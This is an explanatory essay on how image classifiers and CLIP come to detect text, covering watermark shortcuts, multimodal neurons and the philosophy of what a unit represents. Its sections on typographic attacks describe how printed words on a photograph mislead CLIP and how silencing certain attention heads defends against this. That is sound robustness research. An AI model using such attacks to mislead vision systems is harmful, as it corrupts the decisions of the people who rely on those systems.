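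Li and colleagues got better results by training a separate output layer for each known shortcut and combining the layers according to the kind of image. With retrained output layers, the watermark reduced ResNet-50's overall accuracy by 6.2 points instead of 25.4, and the carton gain fell from 30 points to 10. Dependence on texture and background also fell. However, the method works only for known shortcuts. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, warns that a model can pass tests for these and still rely on others.

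### Larger and more recent models

Larger networks and larger datasets reduced the damage in Li and colleagues' tests but did not remove the shortcut. A large vision transformer trained on ImageNet lost only 6.2 points of overall accuracy, but its carton accuracy rose by 34 points. Versions of CLIP, which learns from pictures and captions, lost between 3.6 and 4.9 points overall and gained 12 to 16 on cartons. These models had not been trained on ImageNet's labels, but LAION, a web collection used to train some of them, also contains watermarked cartons. CLIP's carton gains amount to only six to eight pictures, and some versions showed no gain on a newer test set with ten cartons.

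Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *SwordBench*, tested ways of removing unwanted features from CLIP and two other image encoders, SigLIP and DINOv2. They kept the encoders fixed, trained small classifiers on their outputs and included a task with watermarks planted in the training pictures. To remove a watermark, they estimated its direction $v$, a list of numbers scaled to length 1, and subtracted that part of the encoder's output $h$:

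$$\bar h=h-(v\cdot h)\,v$$

Subtracting the component along the watermark's direction can also alter pictures without a watermark. Suppose the watermark's direction is (0.6, 0.8) and wheels have the direction (1, 0). A picture with wheels at strength 5 and no watermark has the output (5, 0). The subtraction changes this to (3.2, −2.4), which weakens the evidence for wheels. Zaigrajew and colleagues call such side effects collateral damage. In their tests, the linear method that was best at separating features still caused some, often more than methods based on sparse autoencoders.

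These results do not show whether models trained in 2025 and 2026 still associate Chinese characters with cartons, because the watermarks were planted and all three encoders date from 2023 or earlier.

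## How CLIP reads words in images

The watermark features in ImageNet networks respond to dense, blocky characters more or less regardless of what they spell. CLIP, which learns from captioned pictures, can tell written words apart and uses them as evidence of what a picture shows. If someone sticks a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as an iPod.

### Why caption matching rewards reading

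CLIP consists of two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder turns a caption into a list of the same length. In training, the model receives a batch of pictures with their captions and has to match them up. If $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between picture $i$ and caption $j$ (the cosine of the angle between their lists), the loss for picture $i$ is

$$L_i=-\ln\frac{e^{\kappa s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{\kappa s_{ij}}}$$

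where $\kappa$ is a scale that the model also learns. This is the cross-entropy loss again, with the captions in the batch taking the place of a fixed list of classes. A matching loss makes each caption find its picture.

Suppose a batch contains four photographs of white mugs, and each caption mentions the name printed on the mug. A unit that detects only the presence of text is equally active on all four, so the model's best option is to give each caption a probability of 25 per cent, for a loss of 1.39. If the model can read the names and gives the right caption a probability of 97 per cent, the loss falls to 0.03. An ImageNet classifier would gain nothing from reading the names, because its label for all four pictures is "coffee mug".

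To use CLIP as a classifier, one writes a caption such as "a photo of a dog" for each class and picks the caption most similar to the picture. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training on the classes.

### Units that respond to a thing and its name

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined the image encoders of several CLIP models. In a mid-sized one, they found a unit that responds to photographs of people dressed as Spider-Man, drawings of him, spiders, and a picture of the word "spider". They call such units multimodal neurons. By contrast, a face unit they showed from InceptionV1 responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Multimodal neurons*, compares the Spider-Man unit to a human brain cell that responded to photographs and sketches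 of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name.

Much of the evidence comes from synthesised images and from the photographs and words that activate a unit most, and it has the weaknesses described earlier. Goh and colleagues tested a few units more thoroughly. For one that responds to Donald Trump, they collected about 650 images spanning its full range of activation and sorted them by hand without seeing the activations. Among images with activations above 30 standard deviations, more than 90 per cent related to Trump. They note that this kind of test measures precision but not recall. They also classified a sample of 50 units from the last convolutional layer and found 76 per cent interpretable, 18 per cent polysemantic and 6 per cent neither. Most people whom CLIP recognises have no unit of their own, and OpenAI found none for San Francisco, although CLIP can often identify photographs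 taken there.

CLIP recognises Chinese, Japanese and Arabic script, and each activates units for the matching region of the world, but Goh and colleagues found no case where it connected a word in a non-Latin script with its meaning. For these scripts, CLIP seems to have only the simpler kind of text detector. CLIP also has units for spelling, such as one that responds to strings resembling "-ing".

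The image encoder mixes spelling and meaning even for English words. When the researchers gave it pictures of single words, the nearest neighbours of "xbox" included "Nintendo" and "Gaming", but also "Box" and "Lightbox". The neighbours of "France" included "Paris" and "Francis".

### Labels that override the object

Goh and colleagues measured how often writing misleads CLIP by printing a word at eight fixed positions on 1,000 ImageNet validation photographs, changing about 7 to 8 per cent of the pixels. They classified the photographs with a linear probe trained on CLIP's image features.

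| Printed text | Class | Photographs given that class (%) |
|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4 |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2 |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5 |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 36.4 |

The probe learned its weights from labelled photographs and did not use the text encoder, so the confusion must already exist in the image features. Some waste containers may have "trash" written on them, which would make the word a learned cue, but photographs of Siamese cats rarely include the word "meow". The dollar signs produced the piggy-bank result because they activate a unit that also responds to piggy banks, which is why the researchers chose them.

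This type of error, known as a typographic attack, is common. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by 26 per cent on average when 99 vision-language models were tested on SCAM, a benchmark of photographs with misleading text.

If CLIP represented a written word and the thing it names in the same way, related words should interfere with its labelling of a picture differently from unrelated ones. This happens in people, who are slower to name a picture when the word printed on it belongs to a similar category. *Language-biased image classification* (Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues, 2022) tested CLIP by printing each of 150 words on each of 274 pictures. When the printed word was one of the specific labels CLIP could choose from, such as "dog", CLIP changed its answer for 74 per cent of the pictures. With broad categories such as "animal", it changed its answer for 93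 per cent. But the words that changed the answer were no closer in meaning to the original label than the words that didn't.

Lemesle and colleagues also compared the encoder's outputs for 156 of the pictures with and without a written word. If the word "animal" had the same effect as an animal in the picture, adding it should have made the outputs for the other pictures more like those for the animal pictures in particular. Instead, the outputs for all the pictures became more alike, and the word "person" had much the same effect. They concluded that the image encoder represents written words separately from the things they name.

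CLIP's training objective rewards a picture's output for being similar to its caption's output, but it doesn't require two pictures that match the same caption to have similar outputs. Suppose a photograph of a dog has the output (1, 0), a picture of the word "dog" has (0, 1), and the caption "a photo of a dog" has (0.71, 0.71). Both pictures have a similarity of 0.71 to the caption, but their similarity to each other is zero.

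The two studies seem to conflict. The choice of model doesn't explain this, because Lemesle and colleagues got the same result with the model design in which Goh and colleagues found the Spider-Man unit. It's more likely that some units respond to both a thing and its name, while most of the encoder's output represents the two separately.

### When the written word reaches the summary token

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the part of CLIP that reads words. They tested five vision transformers of different sizes on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. Each photograph had the name of a wrong class printed at a random position. At every layer, they trained one linear probe to identify the object and another to identify the printed word. Both probes used the summary token, from which CLIP takes its final output.

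The object probe improved gradually from layer to layer. The word probe did poorly in the first half of the network and then improved abruptly, passing 99 per cent accuracy by the last layer in every model. The gains came from the attention heads, which copy information from the image patches to the summary token. The small processing networks between them tended to lower both probes' accuracy.

The probes read only the summary token, so the jump shows when information about the word reaches that token. The patch tokens covering the word may have encoded it several layers earlier.

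To find the heads responsible, Hufe and colleagues added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs that originally contained very little, and calculated a typographic attention score for each head:

$$T=\sum_{x}\frac{\text{attention to text patches in } x}{\text{attention to all patches in } x}$$

The sum runs over the photographs $x$, and only attention from the summary token counts. Suppose a head puts 0.5 of its attention in one photograph on the summary token itself, 0.3 on the text and 0.2 on the rest of the picture. That photograph adds 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2), or 0.6, to the head's score. The text filled the lowest two rows of patches, so in a 14 × 14 grid a head that spread its attention evenly would get only 0.14 per photograph. In the smallest model, most heads did not attend disproportionately to the text, and the few with very high scores were all in the second half of the network. The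 word probe began to improve rapidly only after these heads.

One of these attention heads, in layer 6, also acts as a simple text detector. It gives more attention to the patches when a picture contains writing and more to the summary token when it doesn't. Its attention alone separated word-labelled pictures from ordinary ones with an AUC of 0.887. This score understates how well it detects text, because many of the ordinary pictures that activated it contained watermarks or copyright tags.

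### Silencing the reading heads

Hufe and colleagues went through the heads from the highest score to the lowest, setting each head's contribution to the summary token to zero. They kept each change only if it improved accuracy on the word-labelled training pictures. They stopped when accuracy on ordinary pictures had fallen by one percentage point, or when ten heads in a row had brought no improvement. The last column of the results below comes from a different defence, in which a separate program finds and blurs the text before CLIP receives the picture.

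| Model | Heads silenced | Ordinary pictures (%) | Word-labelled pictures (%) | Word-labelled, text blurred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 74.4 → 75.0 | 46.9 → 66.8 | 68.5 |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 79.8 → 79.5 | 51.9 → 72.2 | 75.1 |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 83.7 → 83.4 | 54.1 → 75.3 | 80.0 |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 83.2 → 82.6 | 46.7 → 68.8 | 79.6 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 85.1 → 84.7 | 61.9 → 78.6 | 80.8 |

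Turning off at most about 10 per cent of CLIP's attention heads raised accuracy on pictures labelled with words by 17 to 22 percentage points and lowered it on ordinary pictures by less than one point. The drop was sometimes larger on other image collections, reaching 1.7 points on one that tests recognition of aircraft types.

Blurring makes the text unreadable but leaves part of the object covered, so the last column gives a rough idea of how well each model could do if it didn't read. After silencing, four models came within five points of that level. ViT-G fell 11 points short, which suggests that the word also reaches its output through heads that the search missed. Blurring was the better defence for every model, but it has to be applied to every new picture, whereas silencing needs no extra work once someone has found the heads.

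Silencing these heads also made the models much worse at reading. In a test of recognising photographed words from a short list of candidates, ViT-B's accuracy fell from 55.5 to 25.0 per cent and ViT-bigG's from 74.8 to 54.5. Accuracy on objects hardly changed, so the heads matter much more for reading than for recognising objects. But they aren't the whole reading mechanism, since ViT-bigG still recognised more than half of the words.

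The search kept heads partly because silencing them helped, so some improvement on similar pictures was expected. But accuracy also rose by 9 to 31 points on three collections of photographs with handwritten notes. Adjusting the heads is a better test of cause than switching them off. Hufe and colleagues fixed the share of attention that the summary token gives to itself at $\alpha$ and scaled its attention to the patches to add up to $1-\alpha$.

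In the example above, raising $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.8 reduces attention to the text from 0.3 to 0.12 and attention to the rest of the picture from 0.2 to 0.08. The head still attends to the same places in the same proportions but passes on less from each. The printed word had less effect on CLIP's answer as $\alpha$ rose and more as it fell. A single large change could affect the answer by putting the network in an unnatural state, but that explanation is less plausible for a steady effect in both directions.

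The defence also works on images other than everyday photographs. In a version of CLIP adapted to diagnose skin cancer, misleading text lowered accuracy on one collection from 84.1 to 62.1 per cent, and switching off the reading heads raised it to 81.4.

### Finding the heads without labels

A head can attend to text without passing on the word, so Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) examined what each head outputs in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*. For the heads in the last fifth of the network, they trained a model related to the sparse autoencoder, which represents each head's output separately as a few active features. For each feature, they then took the images that activate it most and measured how similar those images are to one another, using the average cosine similarity of CLIP's outputs for them.

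A feature for mallards scores high because its images all show much the same thing, while a feature for text scores low because its images might include a bottle, a book cover and an engraved plaque that have only lettering in common. A head's score is the average of its features' scores. The researchers called the lowest-scoring heads lexical and the highest-scoring heads semantic, and left the rest unclassified. This method needs no class labels or pictures with added text.

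A different score, based on how much attention to added text strengthens a head's features, ranked the heads similarly in the late layers of all five models. This agreement makes it less likely that the division into lexical and semantic heads is an artifact of either score.

Silencing the lexical heads raised average accuracy on photographs of objects with misleading sticky notes from 45.6 to 82.4 per cent. The largest gain for a single model was 46.9 points, though the sticky-note collection has fewer than 200 pictures. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 1.0 point on average and by 3.3 points in the largest model. Silencing a head only when its output was unusually strong reduced the largest model's loss to 0.4 points, but average accuracy on the sticky-note pictures then rose to only 76.8 per cent.

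Liu and colleagues also silenced 20 random sets of late heads in each model. On a collection of pictures with computer-generated signs and captions, silencing the chosen heads gave gains of 12.8 to 23.3 points, while the averages for random sets ranged from a loss of 5.1 to a gain of 7.9. The chosen heads beat the best random set in every model, though by only 0.2 points in the largest. Silencing random sets also did much more damage on ordinary pictures, which is stronger evidence that the chosen heads have a particular job.

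These "lexical" heads may not respond specifically to words. When the researchers replaced real words with scrambled characters, the attention-based score ranked the heads almost identically in the smallest model (a correlation of 0.98) and similarly in a larger one (0.79). In the smallest model, even blank borders gave a fairly good ranking, so some of its lexical heads may respond to the edges of pictures in general.

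The features inside the heads are more specific. In a set of pictures that used 100 different words, 69 per cent of the text features in one late layer of the smallest model had the same word in at least five of the ten images that activated them most strongly. That would almost never happen if the features responded to text in general. These heads seem to first find anything that looks like writing, readable or not, and then pass on information about which word it is.

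Silencing such heads has helped much less in larger systems that answer questions about pictures. These systems often use all the patches instead of a single summary token, so the word can influence the answer in many more ways. In July, the same group published *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, which finds text heads in under a minute by testing random directions in each head's output. Silencing them improved average accuracy on questions about misleadingly labelled pictures by 1.0 to 1.7 points in the Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 models, and by at most 0.2 in InternVL3.5. In one comparison by Liu and colleagues, using their label-free method, silencing random heads worked about as well as silencing the chosen ones on the easy and medium questions, so part of this small gain may have little to do with reading.

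### Whether a concept should respond to a written name

One could argue that CLIP is working as it should. People think of spiders when they see a spider, a drawing of one or the word "spider", and a unit that responded only to photographs would look more like a detector for legs and webs. Labels on real objects are also usually correct, so relying on them helps a model trained on web pictures. And if the only options are "a photo of an apple" and "a photo of an iPod", CLIP cannot answer that the picture shows an apple with a note on it.

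The separate reading heads don't refute this, because two routes can lead to one concept, just as people can learn of a fire by seeing it or hearing someone shout. The Spider-Man unit sits near the end of the network, where information from both routes could have combined.

People who read the word "spider" don't usually believe they are looking at a spider. Lemesle and colleagues tested whether CLIP can also tell a word from the thing it names when the captions allow it. With the standard captions, specific words printed on the images changed 74 per cent of its answers. Captions of the form "a red word label over a picture of a dog" reduced this only to 66 per cent. When every caption also named the printed word, so that CLIP had only to choose the object, the figure fell to 35 per cent. Any change of answer counted, so some of the remaining changes may have happened because the lettering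 hid part of the picture.

The limited choice of captions explains many of CLIP's errors, but probably not all. The information needed to avoid these errors is largely present in CLIP's summary token, since the probes in *Dyslexify* could recover both the object and the word from it. CLIP's usual way of choosing a label loses the distinction between the two, because a caption can score highly by matching either one. Goh and colleagues warned that calling these units "concept neurons" might encourage people to read too much into them. They prefer to think of them as topic features, which respond to things that tend to appear together. The Trump unit, for example, also responds to Mike Pence, though more weakly.

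## Whether a detector means what it detects

Goh and colleagues' caution about "concept neurons" touches on the problem of content, or what a thought or other internal state is about, which philosophers have long debated. A unit that fires on something other than text has made a mistake if it means "text", but not if it merely responds to text.

The appendix to *Feature Visualization* labels one unit in InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, "Text, rivets". This unit makes a good test case, and the discussion below assumes that it responds strongly to both text and rivets.

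The blog post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* recommends distinguishing a representation's vehicle from its content. The vehicle is whatever inside the network does the representing, such as a unit or a direction, and the content is what it represents. Researchers often use "feature" for both. Superposition is a hypothesis about vehicles, so even if it is true, it doesn't establish what any vehicle represents.

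### Information and the disjunction problem

On the simplest account, a state represents whatever reliably accompanies it, as the rings of a tree carry information about its age. The philosopher Fred Dretske developed this idea in 1981. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives a later version of his definition, in which a state $R$ indicates a condition $C$ only if $C$ is in fact present and, given normal background conditions,

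$$P(C\mid R)=1$$

Suppose the unit fires strongly on 1,000 image patches, 700 showing text and 300 showing rivets. Given that the unit fires, the probability of text is 0.7, but the probability of "text or rivets" is 1. By this definition, the unit indicates "text or rivets" and doesn't indicate text. It also can never be wrong, because anything else that activates it becomes part of what it indicates. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

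*Use and usability* gives the example of a person wearing glasses that flip the image to show what such an account leaves out. The wearer reaches left for an object on the right, apparently because their visual system misrepresents where it is. But their brain carries as much information about the object's position as anyone else's, so information alone can't explain the mistake.

In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) apply the disjunction problem to current research on neural networks. They argue that methods based on correlation can't determine why a state represents one thing and not another. They also cite a recent proof that larger models have more chance correlations between their activity and any property of interest. A search through thousands of units could therefore find a "text unit" by chance.

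One possible solution is to count only what activates the unit under normal conditions, such as good lighting. That would exclude a blurry shadow that looks like a letter, but not a sharp photograph of rivets.

Dretske proposed that a state's content is fixed during learning, so that only later activations can be mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes two of Fodor's objections. The first is that there is no clear point at which a person stops learning a concept. This is less of a problem for a classifier, since its weights usually stay fixed after training. The second is that a fox that triggers the "dog" state after the learning period might have triggered it during that period too, so the learner may have acquired "dog or fox" instead of "dog". Appealing to what the teacher meant to teach would assume mental content, which the theory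 is supposed to explain. That appeal would also fail for the text unit, because no one was trying to teach the network about text.

Fodor's own solution was that a state means "dog" if foxes trigger it only because dogs do, and not the other way round. In a network, researchers could test this by changing the weights:

- If text and rivets reach the unit through separate earlier units, neither response depends on the other, so the disjunction remains.
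- If the same earlier units respond to any row of small marks, removing them ends both responses, which again doesn't favour text.
- If rivets activate the unit only by weakly exciting earlier letter units, removing those units ends both responses, but making them ignore rivets leaves the response to text. In this case, Fodor's condition favours "text".

However, a researcher can also set the unit's activation directly, and could do so even if text never activated it. Philosophers have raised the same objection about electrodes in the brain, which could trigger a "dog" state whether or not dogs trigger it.

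It may also help to assign the content to a combination of units, or direction, instead of a single unit. If another unit responds only to rivets, subtracting its activation from the text unit's could give a direction that responds to text but not to rivets. Rivets would then no longer be part of the content, but the direction might still respond to meaningless scribbles that look like writing.

### What training shaped the unit to do

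A thing can fail to perform its function. The pineal gland, for example, has the function of secreting melatonin even if damage prevents it from doing so. Teleosemantic theories, including Dretske's later theory and those of Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and Nicholas Shea, use functions to explain how a state can be wrong. In most of them, an item's function is whatever earlier items of its kind did that led to their selection.

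Training differs from natural selection because it repeatedly adjusts one network instead of copying the most successful of many. But the encyclopedia's entry on teleological theories describes several views on which learning can also produce functions. Justin Garson, for instance, argues that a process produces functions if it keeps some things and discards others, even if it doesn't copy them. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) compares the training of language models to artificial selection and argues that a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in reducing the loss.

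The same argument works for image classifiers. In the earlier gradient example, the weights from letter patterns to the unit grew because stronger activation on printed classes lowered the loss. The unit therefore responds to letters partly because doing so improved classification, which is the kind of history these theories require.

*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) objects that teleosemantics presupposes an organised system that uses the state, so it can't explain how representation begins. The later layers of an untrained network have random weights and no organised use for a text signal, but those weights still determine whether a stronger signal would lower the loss. The signal and its use can therefore develop together. Even if the objection holds, it doesn't prevent the theory from giving content to a unit in a trained network, where the later layers are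 already organised.

If functions depend on history, two identical networks could differ in content. Donald Davidson imagined a "Swampman", an exact copy of a person that forms by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. On the standard historical theories, Swampman has no thoughts at first, though many people think he would. By the same reasoning, a network whose random starting weights happened to match those of a trained one would name photographs equally well, but its text unit would represent nothing. According to Landau and Keren, Shea accepts this result for a new Swampman, but thinks his states could gain content as he learned from feedback. A network with fixed weights cannot learn from feedback, so it could not gain content this way.

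A detector's history also matters in real cases. Xu and colleagues found face-selective units in a network that had never received a picture of a human face. Training can't have selected those units for finding human faces, so on a historical account they respond to human faces but don't represent them.

### Whether firing on rivets is a mistake

A variation on the gradient example shows how training could settle what the text unit means. Suppose the unit feeds the "book jacket" score with a weight of 2, the "dog" score with a weight of −1, and the score for "breastplate", whose pictures often show rivets, with a weight of $w$. The current probabilities are 0.3 for "book jacket", 0.3 for "breastplate" and 0.4 for "dog". On a photograph of a breastplate, the gradient on the unit is

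$$2(0.3)+w(0.3-1)-1(0.4)=0.2-0.7w$$

If $w$ is 2, the gradient is −1.2, so training strengthens the response to rivets. The unit's function is then to detect both text and rivets, and firing on either is correct. If $w$ is −1, the gradient is +0.9, so training weakens the response to rivets. Any remaining response is a side effect of detecting text, and firing on rivets is a mistake.

On this view, whether a detector means what it detects is partly an empirical question. Researchers could save copies of a network throughout training and check whether a unit's response to rivets grew because it lowered the loss. A less direct test would be to remove the unit from the trained network. If the network then got worse at recognizing breastplates, the unit's response to rivets was probably useful.

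But even if the unit is making a mistake when it responds to rivets, it doesn't follow that its content is "text". Philosophers often discuss a similar case, a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things, most of which are flies. As *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) explains, Fodor objected that if all and only flies are small, dark and moving, biology gives no reason to say the frog's function is to catch flies rather than small, dark, moving things. A text unit has the same problem if letters and dense rows of strokes always appear together in the training pictures.

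Neander's solution is to look at what the system is causally sensitive to. A frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement but can't detect whether something is nutritious, so its state represents a small, dark, moving thing. Similarly, the text unit probably represents a certain pattern of strokes, since it can't detect whether anyone wrote them. If rivets form the same pattern, the unit is correct to fire on them. It could still be wrong, for example if tiny changes to the pixels made it fire on an image of a blank wall.

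For Millikan, the state's meaning depends instead on what must be true for the system that uses it to succeed in the normal way. The frog's tongue-snapping helps it survive only if the target is food, so the state means "frog food". In the classifier, the later layers use the text unit to raise the scores of several classes. The successful cases included book jackets and web sites, but all involved print. This favours "text", though "an object with print on it" would fit just as well.

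Shea's theory also bases representation on successful results, but doesn't require a clear division between the part that produces a representation and the part that uses it. It requires that the system achieves a result across varied inputs and conditions, that its history stabilised this result, and that its internal states have useful relations to the world. A classifier that learned to name many different book jackets seems to meet these conditions. Its text unit would then represent text if the presence of text explains why the network gets the names right.

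### Whether a watermark unit means "carton"

Neander's and Millikan's theories disagree more sharply about the carton watermark. If a researcher adds the watermark's Chinese characters to a photograph of a dog, a unit that detects them fires. The firing is a mistake if the unit means "carton", but not if it means "watermark".

The encyclopedia describes a thought experiment by Paul Pietroski with the same structure. The kimu are imaginary colour-blind creatures. A mutation gives some of them an enjoyable brain state that red things trigger. These kimu climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise, and so avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because of this protection. On Millikan's theory, the state represents the absence of snorf, because that absence is what made responding to the state useful. On Neander's, it represents red. Pietroski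 points out that the kimu would happily walk up to a red flag in the middle of a crowd of snorf.

The Chinese characters correspond to red in the snorf example, and cartons correspond to the absence of snorfs. Millikan's approach therefore favours "carton" as the meaning of the watermark unit, because its signal helped the later layers when a carton was present. Neander's approach favours "watermark", because the unit responded to the characters and training strengthened that response.

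Calling the unit a "watermark" detector is more useful for predicting the network's behaviour, since it correctly implies that the unit will fire on the altered dog picture. Calling it a "carton" detector helps to explain why training produced it. The network's final "carton" output is different because it is meant to name the object in the picture, so a high carton score for a dog is clearly wrong. On Neander's reading, the mistake occurs in the later weights, which raise the carton score when the unit correctly detects a watermark.

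### Whether a concept needs more than a response

Some philosophers think that a concept gets its meaning from its role in reasoning. Someone who has the concept of text knows that text consists of symbols, that people write it and that it can be false. The text unit has a much smaller role. It raises some class scores and lowers others, which resembles an inference from "there is print" to "this may be a book jacket". But nothing in an ordinary classifier connects the unit to writers or to truth.

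Fodor denied that such inferences determine a concept's meaning, but he still required a concept to be more than a graded response. A person can use the same concept in "this is text", "this isn't text" and "every page has text", and two people can share it. A negative weight lets a classifier treat the absence of text as evidence for a class, which is a limited form of negation, but the classifier's text unit can't be part of a thought about every page.

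A related objection goes back to Edmund Husserl, who criticised the theory that people form general ideas by noticing similarities and ignoring differences. The philosopher Cameron Buckner has argued that convolutional networks form abstractions in much this way, partly through pooling. If so, Husserl's criticism may apply to these networks too.

The argument against explaining concepts by similarity is that any two things are similar in many ways. A printed page resembles a street sign because both have letters, but it also resembles a brick wall because both have horizontal rows. To group the page with the sign, a system has to determine which similarity matters. Saying that they are alike "in having text" uses the concept that needs explaining, and saying that both resemble earlier examples raises the question of why those examples belong together. The explanation is therefore either circular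 or endless. Some conclude that a network needs a separate system of symbols before it can have concepts.

Husserl's argument is less convincing as an account of how a detector forms. The training loss makes some similarities matter more than others, and the network doesn't need a concept of text first. The explanation therefore ends with a causal process, although that process may not single out letters and doesn't give the network words like "every". So the argument doesn't rule out a text detector, but it does show why a detector may fall short of a concept that can be used in logical reasoning.

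### Whether the meaning comes from people

A red octagon means "stop" only because people agreed that it should. Philosophers call this derived meaning. Thoughts seem different, because a person can think about stopping without any such agreement. John Searle argued that a computer's symbols have only derived meaning. In his best-known example, a person who follows rules for manipulating Chinese characters gives sensible answers in Chinese without understanding the language.

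Searle's view is plausible for the names a classifier outputs, because those words get their meaning from people. The classifier's last layer produces 1,000 numbers, and a separate list matches each number to a word. If someone swapped "carton" and "beagle" on that list, the network would do the same arithmetic, but the program would label beagles as cartons.

The text unit isn't on that list. Researchers labeled it after training, and a different label wouldn't change which pictures activate it or how the later layers use it. So any meaning the unit has doesn't come from the label. It might still come indirectly from the people who chose the photographs, the classes and the loss. The encyclopedia's entry on teleological theories notes that functions can't explain how meaning first arises if those functions depend on someone's intentions.

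One reply is that nobody intended the network to have a text unit, even though people chose the task that led to one. Another is that the network Prince and colleagues trained without labels also developed units selective for written words. But people collected that network's pictures and chose its training objective, so the example only weakens the objection.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared using ungrounded symbols to learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary, where every unfamiliar word is defined only by other unfamiliar words. He argued that some symbols must connect to things through the ability to recognise them, and suggested that neural networks could learn this connection. An image classifier partly solves his problem, because its response to text depends on pictures of text and not on a definition. But it receives only photographs, and can't pick up a book or look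 at a sign from another angle. Harnad thought that full grounding would require a robot's ability to interact with the things its symbols stand for.

### Räz on identifying concepts from examples

Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, uses a deliberately undemanding idea of a concept, in which having a concept means having certain abilities and doesn't require consciousness. Räz also separates a concept's extension, which is the things it applies to, from its meaning, which includes its relations to other concepts. For example, the extension of "cat" is all cats, and its meaning includes that cats are animals and usually have fur.

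Räz thinks networks probably learn some of these relations. A scene classifier that uses an aeroplane detector to recognise hangars has apparently learned that aeroplanes and hangars are related, although no label linked them. It is hard to know whether the detector's concept really is "aeroplane", because researchers identify it from a limited set of examples.

Network dissection picks the best match from a fixed list of concepts, so it will give the wrong answer if the right one isn't on the list. Letting people name the active areas avoids this problem, but the same area fits many descriptions. Where a person recognises an aeroplane, the network may detect only a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Räz compares this to W. V. O. Quine's argument that observing how people use a word doesn't settle what the word refers to.

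Researchers can also choose their own examples. In testing with concept activation vectors, they collect pictures with and without a concept, train a linear probe to tell the two sets apart, and use the probe's direction to represent the concept. But if every picture of text also has straight borders, the direction may represent borders instead. Removing the direction may not show which of the two it represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) cites work by Harding showing that one removal method can't distinguish the intended content from other content that accompanies it.

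Räz recommends looking for agreement between methods with different weaknesses, and testing them on artificial pictures in which the parts and textures are labelled too. This is sensible, but two methods can agree because they share a bias. For example, many methods rely on people looking for familiar categories, so these methods may all miss an unfamiliar one.

Besides collecting examples, researchers could make eight kinds of picture, covering every combination of letters, borders and flat colour, and measure the unit's response to each. If the response depends only on the letters, "borders" is no longer a good explanation. Reading the weights also helps.

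Neuroscientists have the same problem. Poldrack (2020) points out in *The physics of representation* that a photograph on a computer screen strongly activates the brain's primary visual area. That response alone doesn't show whether the area detects scenes, edges or even pictures on computer screens. Researchers narrowed the possibilities by testing simple elements of images separately. They also use statistical models to estimate how much each of several correlated features contributes to the response, but Poldrack warns that such a model can't rule out a feature nobody included. He still concludes that both brains and artificial networks have genuine representations.

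Räz is right that examples alone don't determine meaning, but controlled tests can rule out many alternative descriptions of what a unit detects. If two descriptions agree on every possible picture, the network would process pictures the same way whichever is correct. Any remaining difference between them would have to come from the unit's history or its relations to other concepts.

Räz raises the further difficulty that a network may form its concepts as a set. In studies of colour words, languages with more colour terms divide the range of colours differently, so adding a term can move the boundaries of the others. Similarly, adding a class such as "brick wall" to the training labels might make a text unit less responsive to rows of marks. Two networks could then have text units with slightly different contents. Räz offers this only as an analogy, because researchers have few methods for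 studying a network's concepts as a whole.

### Freiesleben on single units

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) sets two conditions for part of a model to represent a concept. The part must be active when the concept applies, and removing or changing the part must remove or change the concept's role in the prediction. The part then represents the concept in the same sense that the variable $m$ represents mass in Newton's laws, which doesn't require anything like a thought.

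He concludes that networks probably learn both human concepts and others that people don't use. Engineers can reuse a trained network for new tasks, which suggests that it has learned generally useful features. But an adversarial image can make a network mistake a panda for a gibbon, so it must also rely on features that people don't. For example, a network might recognise sweaters from a fine texture typical of them, whereas a person would look at the shape.

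This fits Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues' finding that most of the filters important to a class did not match a named part. However, Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it. By that definition, a strange texture becomes a human concept once researchers learn to describe it, so which concepts count as human depends partly on how far research has progressed.

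His main conclusion is that networks don't store human concepts in individual units. He notes that even the best examples in the first network dissection study had an intersection over union of at most 30 per cent, and that the threshold for a detector was only 4 per cent. In one network, up to 37 units matched "airplane". Removing single units usually did little damage, so he infers that removing all 37 would probably have only a minor effect.

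These scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because the fixed activation threshold can keep them low even for a perfectly selective unit. The inference about the 37 units is also doubtful, since several units can have the same function. When Bau and colleagues removed the 20 most important units together, the network could barely recognise ski resorts.

Freiesleben ends by challenging readers to show him a network in which individual units are active with human concepts and removing those units destroys the concepts' role. The ski-resort experiment doesn't fully meet this challenge, because the researchers chose units for their effect rather than for what they responded to. The face units that Prince and colleagues silenced come closer, because they were chosen for what they responded to, and silencing them impaired recognition of some classes. But the researchers silenced a large group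 of units, so the result supports the idea that networks represent concepts in groups of units. Freiesleben's definition allows for that, since it applies to any part of a model.

He is therefore probably right about most single units, including the one for text and rivets. He lists Räz among those who think single units represent concepts, but the two disagree less than this suggests, because Räz also writes that networks spread concepts over many units and even several layers.

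The table applies each view to the text unit, still assuming that it responds strongly to both text and rivets.

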